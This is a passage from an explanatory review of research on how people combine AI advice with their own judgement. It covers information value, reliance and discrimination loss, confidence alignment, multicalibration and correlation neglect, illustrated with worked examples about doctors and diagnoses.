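| SHAP | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) |
| SHAP with highlights | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |
| All participants | 6.24 (5.99 to 6.50) | 5.96 (5.68 to 6.24) |

The highlights produced a larger improvement than SHAP alone (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.010) when participants worked with the AI that had more to add. Guo and colleagues also conclude that this AI led to greater improvements than the other, but their results support this only when participants saw the highlights. Across all participants, the difference between the two AIs was not statistically significant (p = 0.555 after correction for multiple tests, about 0.14 without it). In the two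 conditions without highlights, the improvement was slightly larger with the AI that had less to add.

This pattern may mean that people couldn't benefit from the AI's extra information until something showed them where it was. With the other AI, participants improved less with the highlights than without them, perhaps because the highlights drew attention to features participants had already considered. The significance tests treat each participant's 12 estimates as independent, which probably makes the p-values too small.

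Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept in which they built in the complementarity. They hid the meaning of two features from people and gave those features to one of the AIs. In practice, nobody arranges for the partners to know different things, and either of them may have private information that the researchers never record. The experiment also measured augmentation, which is how much people improved on their own estimates.

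Guo and colleagues found some further support in existing data from 1,088 people who had judged art, sarcasm, cities and census records with AI advice. They report that the AI's added value predicted how much people improved, but the relationship was rough, and four tasks are too few to establish a pattern. People improved most on art, where the AI had the most to add, but they improved more on cities, where it had the least to add, than on census records.

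### Information that goes unused

The same measures can show whether existing human judgements and AI predictions contain different information. Guo and colleagues compared radiologists' reports on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital with five image models' predictions of cardiac dysfunction, which the researchers defined by the results of two blood tests. Every model added at least 20% of the total available information value to the reports, and the reports added some value to every model's predictions.

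These figures may overstate what the models would add for a working radiologist. A rule-based program reduced each written report to a label of positive, negative or uncertain. A written report can also describe how severe a finding is and what else might explain it, but the labels leave this out. In the running example, the doctor's judgement adds nothing to the team when her confidence isn't recorded, and something similar could happen to a radiologist's judgement.

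Guo and colleagues also used the X-ray data to compare the models without choosing a payoff function. Doctors may, for instance, weigh a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients. The statistician David Blackwell defined one signal as more informative than another if it is worth at least as much in every decision problem. To check this, it is enough to test a family of simple payoff functions that differ in the probability at which the best action switches. One of the five models, a vision transformer, added the most to the reports across the whole family, so a hospital could prefer it without first deciding how bad each error is.

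In their other demonstration, Guo and colleagues showed that an AI had information that people did not pass on. They reanalysed an experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes (videos manipulated by software). Participants gave a probability, saw the prediction of a model that was about 65% accurate, and could then revise their answer. Guo and colleagues scored the probabilities with the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance from the truth. They expressed the information in each set of answers as a share of the total available from the predictions, the human answers and seven visible features of the videos.

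| Answers | Share of the available information value |
|---|---|
| People alone | About 15% |
| The AI alone | About 65% |
| People after seeing the AI's prediction | About 30% |

Seeing the AI's prediction doubled the information in people's answers, but more than half of the information in the prediction still didn't reach those answers. If participants had copied the prediction, their answers would have contained 65% of the total. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that people relied on the AI without processing the information in the videos. That explains why most of the visible features could have added as much to people's answers after they saw the prediction as before. But if people had relied on the AI consistently, their answers would have been much closer to 65%. It seems more likely that they followed it in some cases and not in others, without being able to tell when they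 should.

Analysing the features separately suggests that people missed some of the information in a flickering face. This feature would have added more to their judgements than to the AI's predictions, so the AI was already making better use of it. An earlier version of the analysis, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, proposes that explanations should draw attention to features like this one. The presence of a person with dark skin would have added more to the AI's predictions than to people's judgements. The formula counts this as useful information because it was associated with the outcome in this set of videos, but that doesn't justify using it to judge anyone's video. Guo and colleagues warn against drawing causal or demographic conclusions from the label.

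### Following the AI too rarely, or in the wrong cases

When a team falls short of what its information allows, the person may be following the AI too often or too rarely, or may be following it in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, the same four researchers separate these losses. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They then work out the best payoff, $R_m$, that anyone could get with that reliance level by choosing the right disagreements in which to follow it. If $R$ is the ideal team's payoff and $B$ is the actual team's, the total loss splits in two:

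$$R - B = \underbrace{(R - R_m)}_{\text{reliance loss}} + \underbrace{(R_m - B)}_{\text{discrimination loss}}$$

The doctor who keeps half of her guesses has only reliance loss. She and the AI disagree on 38 of every 100 patients, and she is guessing in 25 of those cases. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in all 25, or about two thirds of the disagreements. She follows it in half of the 25, or about a third of the disagreements. Her guesses are all equally unreliable, so she couldn't have chosen better cases in which to follow it as often as she did. The whole 7.5-point shortfall from 85% therefore comes from following the AI too rarely.

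Another doctor might follow the AI in the ideal number of disagreements, 25 of 38, but pick them at random, sometimes giving up a confident answer and sometimes keeping a guess. Her team would be right 76.6% of the time, slightly less than the first doctor's 77.5%, and all of the loss would be discrimination loss. She would need to learn which cases to trust the AI in, since trusting it more or less overall would not help.

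Researchers more often define appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By that definition, even the ideal decision-maker relies on the AI too much, because following it in those 25 cases means accepting five wrong answers that nobody could have identified at the time. The definition can also produce contradictions. A team that does worse than the AI alone appears to rely on it too little, but most of the team's mistakes may come from accepting bad advice, which counts as over-reliance.

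Guo and co-authors applied their method to three published experiments. In one by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI that was much better at it than they were. An ideal decision-maker who could choose between the human's answer and the AI's would have done only slightly better than the AI alone, so almost no complementarity was possible, however well people used the advice. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with an AI of similar ability. The teams outperformed both partners but did much worse than an ideal decision-maker would have. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations led people to rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this accounted for little of the loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions.

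In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but they were slightly worse at telling which cases to follow it in. Changing the procedure can therefore reduce the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little without reducing the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

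These estimates of discrimination loss are probably too high. The main analysis treats each case as unique, so its "ideal" decision-maker in effect knows which partner was right. In the running example, that would raise the benchmark from 85% to 94%, the share of patients for whom at least one partner is right. The researchers repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which avoids this problem, and report that their conclusions held. The method also assumes the person must choose one of two answers, so it doesn't suit tasks such as pricing a house, where she can choose a figure in between.

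### When researchers and participants solve different problems

These calculations make sense only if participants know which problem the researchers will score them on. When they do, a poor decision has a limited number of possible causes, as Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) explain in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, the published version of their review of 46 studies. The person may start with wrong beliefs about how common each outcome is, misread the signal, update her beliefs incorrectly, or choose the wrong action given those beliefs.

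One of their examples of an unclear problem is an experiment in which researchers tell participants that a model predicts flight delays with 80% accuracy, but not how often flights are late. Whether participants should believe a predicted delay can depend on that missing rate. If half of all flights are late and the model is equally accurate for late and punctual ones, a predicted delay has an 80% chance of being real. If only one flight in ten is late, the chance is 31%. Participants who assume that delays are rare will sensibly ignore many of the warnings. If the researchers built their test from equal numbers of late and punctual flights, they will conclude that people rely on the AI too little.

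Hullman and colleagues also found that, of the 39 studies that faulted people's decisions, only 7 analysed the answers with the scoring rule that determined participants' pay, and 14 paid a flat amount regardless of performance.

Hullman and colleagues disagree with researchers who leave details out in the belief that participants will then draw on their own goals and experience, as they do in real life. They argue that people in an experiment don't have the goals they would have elsewhere. Someone who might miss a wedding because of a late flight examines the forecast differently from someone who stands to lose 50 cents. Participants will also fill the gaps in different ways, and the researchers can't know how.

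The critique doesn't undermine the finding that teams often score lower than the better partner alone. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment with an underspecified problem can still show that one arrangement produced more accurate decisions than another. But such an experiment can't show that people in the worse arrangement reasoned badly. The evidence that teams fall short is therefore stronger than the evidence for many of the explanations that blame over-reliance or under-reliance.

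### Real people and the ideal decision-maker

Jessica Hullman wrote in a blog post about the critique that her group's approach had met resistance, and she suspects that some people distrust anything described as "rational". A reasonable objection behind this is that people aren't ideal Bayesians, so a measure of what an ideal Bayesian could do with a signal may be of little use for predicting what a doctor will do with it.

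Guo and colleagues and Hullman and colleagues both reply that they don't assume people reason this way. The ideal payoff is an upper limit however people actually decide, because nobody can consistently get more out of a set of signals than the best possible use of them would give. Without a standard like this, researchers couldn't tell whether a team performed poorly because it wasted good information or because it never had any.

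This reply successfully defends the upper limit, but the limit doesn't predict how much people will improve. In the four tasks with art, sarcasm, cities and census records, people's improvement was between 12% and 37% of the value that the AI's advice could have added to their judgements. In the house-price experiment, the AI with more to add was no more helpful until people saw the highlights. A low limit is therefore more conclusive than a high one. If even an ideal team would barely outperform the AI, as with the hotel reviews, retraining the people or redesigning the display can't produce much complementarity. A high limit shows that a larger improvement is possible, but people may not achieve it.

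The limit also accounts only for the signals that researchers have recorded. An AI's warning may prompt a doctor to examine the patient again and find something that was in neither her first judgement nor the AI's data. With this new information, the team can do better than the calculated limit.

An AI can even help someone without adding any information. The formula assumes that she makes ideal use of her own judgement, both with and without the signal, but she may not. Suppose a doctor correctly puts the chance of disease at 40% and regards a missed case as twice as bad as an unnecessary treatment. She should treat the patient, because the chance is above the one-third threshold at which treatment becomes the better choice for her, but she decides against it because the disease is unlikely. A program that only calculated the threshold for her would have zero information value, because it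 would add nothing to what she knows about the patient, but it would still improve her decision.

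## Fitting the AI to what the human already knows

An ideal decision-maker can combine signals by any rule, but people tend to use a simple one. They become readier to act as the AI's confidence or their own increases. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that someone who decides this way can miss the best decisions even when the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

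Calibration only describes an average over all the patients to whom the AI gives the same chance of disease, and a doctor who has examined a patient knows more than that average. Suppose the AI gives a group of patients a 60% chance of disease. Among those who worry the doctor, 90% might have the disease, or 45% might. The AI is calibrated in both cases, as long as the rate among the patients who don't worry her brings the group's average to 60%.

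### A rule that looks safe

In the model, a person decides whether to act. Acting is better if a certain event happens, and not acting is better if it doesn't. The AI reports the event's probability, $b$, based on the recorded features of the case. Before seeing $b$, the person forms her own confidence, $h$, which she can base on information the AI doesn't have. Her confidence takes one of a few ordered levels, such as low and high, because behavioural studies suggest that people distinguish only a few.

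A decision rule is monotone if raising either confidence, or both, never turns a decision to act into a decision not to act. Writing $\pi = 1$ for acting and $\pi = 0$ for not acting:

$$\pi(h,b) \le \pi(h',b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

For example, a doctor who would treat a patient if she and the AI were both 70% confident that treatment would help should also treat if both were 80% confident. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this rational. That seems too strong, because a doctor who knew how often treatment helps at each combination of confidence levels would break the rule whenever that led to better decisions. The rule better describes a sensible person who takes higher confidence as stronger evidence and hasn't discovered the exceptions.

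People do seem to decide roughly like this. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions from the experiment with art, sarcasm, cities and census records, and found that the higher the AI's confidence in an answer, the further participants moved towards it, whatever their own confidence had been. People also weigh advice against their own confidence. In an exploratory analysis, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of a person's confidence before seeing the AI was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a recommendation that conflicted with their answer.

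To see how the rule can fail, suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether a patient has a disease. The doctor's confidence that the patient has it is either low or high, the AI's is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the four combinations are equally common.

| AI's confidence | Her confidence | True chance of disease | Best rule | Best monotone rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Low | 0.10 | Don't treat | Don't treat |
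| 0.4 | High | 0.70 | Treat | Treat |
| 0.6 | Low | 0.75 | Treat | Treat |
| 0.6 | High | 0.45 | Don't treat | Treat |
| **Right decisions** | | | **72.5%** | **70%** |

The AI is calibrated, since the disease rates of 0.10 and 0.70 average 0.4, and those of 0.75 and 0.45 average 0.6, matching its confidence in each case. The doctor's confidence is informative too: 57.5% of the patients she is more worried about have the disease, compared with 42.5% of the others. But when the AI's confidence is 0.6, the disease is more common among the patients she is less worried about. If she treats those patients, under a monotone rule she must also treat the ones she is more worried about, most of whom are healthy.

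Such a pattern could arise if a harmless scar looks like the disease on a scan. The scar would raise both her confidence and the AI's, so many of the patients for whom both are high would have only a scar. When the AI's confidence is high and hers is low, the AI has probably detected something other than a scar.

In this example, the monotone rule is still right more often than the AI alone (60%) or her own judgement alone (57.5%). How much she loses by using a monotone rule depends on her payoffs. If missing the disease is twice as bad as treating a healthy patient, her threshold is again one third, and the best rule is to treat everyone except the patients in the first row. That rule is monotone, so she loses nothing. But if treating a healthy patient is twice as bad as missing the disease, she should treat only when the chance of disease is above two thirds. The best rule is then to treat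 the patients in the two middle rows, while the best monotone rule is to treat nobody, which makes no use of either her judgement or the AI's.

### Why calibration can't rule this out

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that in infinitely many decision problems of this kind, every monotone rule does worse than the best rule, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the event becomes likelier as the human's confidence rises.

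The proof relies on the reversal in the last two rows of the table. Let $c$ be the probability above which acting is better. Take two levels of human confidence that occur with the same AI confidence, and suppose the chance of the event is above $c$ at the lower level and below $c$ at the higher level. A monotone rule acts at least as often at the higher level as at the lower one. If it acts more often at the higher level, swapping what it does at the two levels raises the payoff. If it acts equally often at both, acting less at the higher level or more at the lower level raises the payoff. Either way, a non-monotone rule does better. Calibration doesn't prevent the reversal, because it fixes only the average chance of the event across the levels of human confidence.

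A more accurate AI wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The theorem holds even if the AI reports the exact probability of the event given everything in the patient's record, because the doctor's confidence also depends on things outside the record. But the theorem shows only that such problems exist, not how often a real doctor would face one. The constructions in its proof are artificial, as the paper acknowledges.

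*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a related result about combining several calibrated judges. Any strategy guaranteed never to be less accurate than the worst judge must essentially always defer to the same judge, except when another judge is completely certain. The guarantee is very demanding because it has to hold however the judges' errors are related. Doing better requires some knowledge of what the judges' assessments indicate in combination, such as how often patients have the disease when the AI's confidence is 0.6 and the doctor's is high.

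### Confidence alignment

The property that makes monotone rules safe is confidence alignment, which Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call human-alignment. It holds perfectly if the event never becomes less likely as the two confidences rise:

$$P(Y=1 \mid h,b) \le P(Y=1 \mid h',b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

Here $Y=1$ means that the event happens. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation, meaning the largest drop in the event's probability when neither confidence falls. In the example it is 0.30, because the probability drops from 0.75 to 0.45 when the AI's confidence is 0.6 and the doctor's goes from low to high. The only other violation is a drop of 0.25 when the doctor's confidence is high and the AI's goes from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected alignment error is the average violation over all the pairs that the definition compares, counting pairs without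 a violation as zero. In the example it is 0.06.

If alignment is perfect, some monotone rule is as good as the best rule of any kind. If it is imperfect, the loss is limited. Let $\alpha$ be the largest violation, and let $u(t,y)$ be the payoff from decision $t$ when the outcome is $y$. (The formal definition also allows for setting aside a small share of cases.) Then some monotone rule falls short of the best rule by at most

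$$\alpha\left[u(1,1)-u(0,1)+\tfrac{3}{2}\big(u(0,0)-u(1,0)\big)\right]$$

When the payoff is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, the bound is $2.5\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the maximum alignment error. The bound is very loose in the example, where it allows a loss of 75 percentage points and the actual loss is 2.5 points. It is informative only when $\alpha$ is small. If $\alpha$ is 0.02, a doctor who finds the best monotone rule loses at most 5 points.

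Alignment makes an AI's confidence safe to use, but not necessarily useful. An AI that gave every patient the same probability would add no information value, yet it would be perfectly aligned with any doctor whose own confidence was monotone. The same is true of an AI that repeated the doctor's confidence back to her.

### Calibrating within each level of human confidence

One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a standard of fairness. It requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups of cases as well as overall. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez group cases by the human's level of confidence. When the AI gives patients a 60% probability of having the disease, 60% of them should have it, both among those the doctor is highly confident about and among those she is less confident about.

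This is sufficient because, if the AI is calibrated at every level of her confidence, the chance of the event at any combination of confidences equals the AI's number, so it can't fall when that number rises. If the AI's number is off by at most $\alpha/2$ at each level, the chance can fall by at most $\alpha$, since two errors in opposite directions add up.

In the example, the recalibrated AI would report 0.10, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.45 in place of 0.4 and 0.6. The doctor could then treat whenever the number was above 0.5 and be right 72.5% of the time. For the patients she is highly confident about, 0.4 becomes 0.70 and 0.6 becomes 0.45, so recalibration has to reverse the AI's original order. Making the AI more or less confident for every patient could not reverse it.

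The recalibrated number already includes her confidence, so she should no longer adjust it. If she sees 0.45 and treats the patient anyway because she is worried, she counts her worry twice. The software now combines her confidence with the model's prediction, which she used to do in her head. This may improve her decisions, but she has to know about it. Two doctors looking at the same scan would see different numbers if their confidence differed, which could confuse them if nobody had told them why.

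The designer collects past cases with the AI's confidence, the human's confidence and the outcome, and groups them by the human's confidence. Within each group, the designer sorts the cases into bins of equal size according to the AI's confidence. For future cases that fall in a bin, the designer replaces the AI's confidence with the share of past cases in that bin in which the event happened. The hard part is getting enough data, because every bin in every group needs enough cases for a reliable estimate. With a fixed number of bins, halving the permitted error requires about four times as many cases. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a method designed specifically for alignment to need less data, because multicalibration guarantees more than alignment requires.

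### When distorted confidence helps

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez set out partly to explain the puzzling result that people made better decisions when an AI overstated its confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) reported this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, using the four tasks with art, cities, sarcasm and census records. Their "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers. After seeing this advice, people changed their response only about half of the time. The researchers fitted a model of when and how much people would change their responses, then used it to choose how much to exaggerate the advice's confidence without changing which answer it favoured.

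In an experiment, 50 people per task saw either the original or the exaggerated advice, assigned at random. Exaggeration improved accuracy and confidence on nearly all the tasks. With new participants in Britain, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the art task and 1.7 on the cities task.

Confidence alignment can't explain this result. Alignment depends only on the order of the AI's confidence values, and the exaggeration stretched the values without changing their order, so people could have applied any monotone rule to the original advice that they could apply to the exaggerated advice. A simpler explanation is that people were following the advice too rarely. On their own they were right 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the task, while the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. The gains were also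 larger on the tasks where the advice was more accurate, as this explanation would predict. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that exaggerated confidence can mislead users and don't recommend the method for practical use.

Understating an AI's confidence can help in a different way. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and were then tested without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0 or 1, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

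Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect. Their accuracy rose no more than the other groups', and they didn't learn which cells deserved more certainty. They had just become less certain in general, which fits other evidence that people's confidence drifts towards that of an AI they work with. Like exaggeration, this shift preserves the order of the judgements, so it wouldn't by itself align a person and an AI.

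### Evidence that alignment matters

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for the effects of alignment in the existing data on the same four tasks. They scored each set of answers on the scale used for the sepsis models, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Alignment was best on the cities task, where they found only one violation. This was also the only task on which people with advice outscored the AI alone. The researchers take this as support for the theory.

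The other tasks fit less well. Alignment was worst on census records, with a maximum error of 0.298, yet people with advice scored 0.799, almost the same as the AI's 0.800. Alignment was much better on art, with a maximum error of 0.058, but people with advice scored 0.820 and the AI 0.867. The estimates are also rough because, despite thousands of predictions, each task had only about 32 questions, which the researchers divided by the AI's confidence into eight bins averaging four questions each. The researchers also urge caution because comparing different tasks can't show what would happen if alignment changed on a single task.

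*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They guessed the colour of a card picked at random from the pile and stated their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise their guess. They gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, and received a bonus of 12 pence per point at the end. Of the 703 participants, 401 were divided among four groups, and the other 302 supplied the data for recalibration.

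The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards participants saw. Suppose the AI gives red a 60% chance, and the pile is equally likely to be 70% red or 50% red. The AI is calibrated, but it can't distinguish the two piles, so the participant's cards are useful if they indicate which pile she has. One group saw an unbiased sample of cards. A second group saw cards that exaggerated the difference between the piles, so a participant would typically see about 18 red cards from the redder pile and 5 from the other. For the third group, the bias was reversed. A participant would typically see about 9 red cards from the redder pile and 16 from the other, so she would be more confident of red when red was less likely. The fourth group saw cards with the same misleading bias, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI within each of four levels of human confidence.

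| Cards that participants saw | Maximum alignment error | Expected alignment error | AI's calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.0003 | 0.055 |
| Difference exaggerated | 0.10 | 0.0007 | 0.090 |
| Misleading | 0.20 | 0.0069 | 0.036 |
| Misleading, AI recalibrated | 0.12 | 0.0024 | 0.033 |

Poor calibration can't explain the poor alignment in the third group, because the AI there was better calibrated than in the first two groups.

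The researchers then checked how often each participant's final guess matched the majority colour of the pile, which was the best possible guess. When the first guess had been wrong, participants in the two well-aligned groups switched to the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the misleading group. When the first guess had been right, they abandoned it 1 to 2 points more often. Recalibration improved the results by about 2 points in both situations, although the evidence was weak when the first guess had been wrong.

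The 2-point gain is a better guide than the 15-point gap to what a designer could achieve. The misleading and recalibrated groups saw cards with the same bias, so the main difference between them was the AI's number. The 15-point gap compares groups that saw different kinds of cards and therefore went wrong in different rounds, and splitting the results by the first guess doesn't fully correct for this. But recalibration removed only part of the misalignment, so a more thorough version might gain more than 2 points.

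It is also uncertain how misalignment affected accuracy. In an appendix to the preprint of the study, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how accurate participants could have been with the best monotone rule. This limit was barely lower in the groups with poorer alignment, and the groups' actual results differed by more. Misalignment therefore did little harm by limiting what a monotone rule could achieve, but it may have made a good rule harder to find.

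Participants also had the wrong idea of what the AI knew. They were told it saw every card in the pile but might make unknown errors. Its number was actually about as informative as seeing 13 cards, fewer than the 21 they saw themselves. Someone who believed the instructions could reasonably have trusted the AI too much.

### Learning whom to trust

Some theoretical work supports the idea that alignment makes a good rule easier to find. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) consider someone who makes many decisions with an AI and learns the outcome each time. They measure her regret, the total payoff she loses while learning compared with someone who used the best rule from the start.

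Without alignment, she may have to learn what to do at each combination of confidences separately. If there are $|H|$ levels of human confidence, $|B|$ levels of AI confidence and $T$ decisions, then for any way of learning there is some problem in which her regret is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{|H|\cdot|B|\cdot T}$$

Under perfect alignment, the best rule has a simpler form. For each level of her own confidence there is a threshold, and she should act whenever the AI's confidence is above it. A learner who uses this fact can keep the regret to the order of

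$$\sqrt{|H|\cdot T\log T}$$

The amount she has to learn no longer depends on how many confidence levels the AI has. If she has four levels of confidence and the AI reports whole percentages, she has to learn four thresholds instead of what to do at about 400 combinations. Each case also helps her assess every possible threshold for her confidence level in that case, because once she knows the outcome, she can work out how each threshold would have done.

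The researchers tested this by running learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. An algorithm that assumed alignment had lower regret than one that learned each combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect in all five tasks. The exception was census records, where the chance of the event often did not rise with the AI's confidence. The same would happen with the doctor in the example, who should treat the patients she is highly confident about when the AI's confidence is 0.4 but not when it is 0.6. A rule that she treats above some threshold of AI confidence cannot express that.

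These results concern algorithms, and people may not learn in the same way. The results also assume that the human learns the outcome whatever she decides. A trader can see how a stock performed without buying it, but a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave open how much alignment helps in cases like the loan.

### What alignment leaves open

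Alignment concerns the order of probabilities. It doesn't require the human and the AI to agree, or determine who should prevail when they disagree. The definition compares two combinations of their confidences only when neither confidence is lower in the second, so it doesn't directly restrict how a case where only the AI is confident compares with one where only the human is. The table below shows two situations in which the AI is calibrated and alignment is perfect.

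| AI's confidence | Her confidence | Chance of disease if she knows more | Chance of disease if the AI knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Low | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | High | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | Low | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | High | 0.90 | 0.65 |

If right and wrong decisions have the same payoffs in both situations, she should follow her own judgement in the first and the AI's in the second. The advice could change her decision when she and the AI disagree, but she can't tell from alignment alone which situation she is in. She has to learn that from experience, or someone has to tell her.

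Measuring alignment also requires recording the doctor's confidence before she sees the AI's answer. Most working systems don't ask for it, and asking in every case takes time. People may round their confidence or report it carelessly, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues warn that such noise can affect both the measurement of alignment and the recalibration. Doctors may also mean different things by "high" confidence. The card-game researchers pooled their participants' answers to get about 6,200 rounds after exclusions, or roughly 300 for each combination of human confidence level and AI bin. Few doctors could supply that many cases of their own with a recorded confidence and a known outcome. The recalibration may also go out of date as a doctor gains experience and her confidence changes meaning.

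The theory is limited to two actions and two outcomes. If a patient might have flu, pneumonia or a blood clot, the doctor's belief is a set of probabilities, so there is no single sense in which she is "more confident". A definition of alignment would have to specify which changes in belief should favour which actions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez think an extension is feasible if someone can find suitable conditions on the payoffs, but they expect sequences of decisions to be much harder. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* suggests that with more than two outcomes, it may help to predict a set of likely answers instead of a single one.

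Even a full set of probabilities would leave out the human's reasons for them. Two doctors may both be 60% confident that a patient has pneumonia, one because she heard a crackle in the lungs and the other because she read the same X-ray as the AI. The AI's reading of the X-ray is new evidence for the first doctor but largely repeats what the second already knows. Recalibrating by confidence would give both doctors the same number, which would be right on average but could be wrong for each of them.

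Multicalibration could in principle take account of this, because a designer could group cases by what the doctor has examined or which findings she has noticed, as well as by level of confidence. But five yes-or-no questions about what she knows, combined with four levels of confidence, would make 128 groups, and giving each group as much data as the card-game researchers had for each level would take about 200,000 cases. The original multicalibration algorithm allows groups to overlap, so it wouldn't need a separate group for every combination of answers. It would still need enough cases in each group, and the number its guarantee requires rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks. For most decisions, it would probably be more practical to find out what she has already seen in the case at hand and use that to choose what to tell her.

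## How people combine AI advice with their own judgement

Suppose a doctor and an AI read the same X-ray, and each puts the chance of pneumonia at 80%. If both have read it correctly, the AI's answer is the same evidence over again, and she should still believe 80%. But if she takes it as independent evidence, she will multiply the odds. Assuming that half of such patients have pneumonia, 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so she gets

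$$\frac{4}{1}\times\frac{4}{1}=\frac{16}{1}, \qquad \frac{16}{17}\approx 94\%$$

Suppose also that treatment gains 1 if the patient has pneumonia and loses 9 if he doesn't. If the probability of pneumonia is $p$, the expected gain from treating him is $p - 9(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 90%. She would have left him untreated without the AI, but after seeing its answer she treats him, at an expected loss of 1 per case. The AI's answer was correct and calibrated, but it added nothing to what she knew and made her decision worse.

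Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the mistake of treating two judgements as independent evidence when they rest partly on the same facts. Enke and Zimmermann demonstrated it in experiments where people combined information from several sources, and other researchers have found it in financial decisions.

Multiplying the odds is right when the evidence is independent. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. Two flags raise it to 83% if they rest on different evidence, but leave it at 6.5% if both rest on the same shadow on the same scan. A doctor who doesn't know what the AI based its answer on can't tell which figure applies. Real cases usually fall in between, since even a second reading of the same scan can reveal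 a misreading.

### New information and the cost of misusing it

Amin and colleagues build a model around this mistake. They split the benefit of an AI into two parts:

$$\text{benefit of the AI} = \text{value of its new information} - \text{cost of misusing it}$$

The value of the new information is how much the AI would add for an ideal decision-maker. The loss from misuse is how much the human loses by combining the two signals badly. When the score is squared error, this loss is the average squared distance between the human's estimate and the ideal estimate. In the X-ray example, the value of the new information is 0 and the loss from misuse is 1. Both can increase together, because people may misuse an AI more when it has more to add.

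To work out when each part is larger, the model requires a measure of overlap. The model treats evidence as many small, equally informative facts about an unknown quantity. The human has some of these facts and the AI uses some, and each reports an average. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's facts that the human already has.

The strength of evidence is its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Let $\tau_0$ be the precision of general background knowledge, $\tau_H$ that of the human's evidence and $\tau_A$ that of the AI's, and let $T$ be the sum of the three. The human knows how reliable each source is, and her only mistake is to treat them as independent. Her average squared error with the AI's help is then

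$$\frac{1}{T}+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

The first term is the error she would have if none of the evidence overlapped, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The AI improves on her unaided judgement if

$$\tau_A > (2\lambda-1)(\tau_0+\tau_H)$$

If less than half of the AI's evidence is already hers, the right-hand side is negative, so even a weak AI helps. If more than half is, a weak AI makes her worse, because she double-counts more than she learns. The AI alone does better than the assisted human if

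$$2\lambda\tau_A(\tau_0+\tau_A) > \tau_H(\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A)$$

For example, suppose a doctor must estimate the size of a tumour from equally noisy measurements. Her background knowledge is as informative as 12 measurements, and she has 12 actual measurements as well. She already has two thirds of the AI's measurements. In the table, guessing the typical size every time gives an error of 1. Her error without the AI is 0.50.

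| Measurements the AI uses | AI alone | Doctor who neglects overlap | Ideal use of both reports | Best option with this doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (4 shared) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 | The doctor alone |
| 12 (8 shared) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | The doctor with the AI |
| 15 (10 shared) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 | The AI alone |

As the AI improves, it first impairs her judgement, then complements it, and finally does better without her. Complementarity occurs only while the AI uses between 8 and 13 measurements. With an overlap below one half, there would be no impairment at the start. Above an upper limit, there would be no complementarity at any stage, and the best option would pass directly from the doctor alone to the AI alone. That limit is

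$$\bar\lambda = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0+\tau_H)}$$

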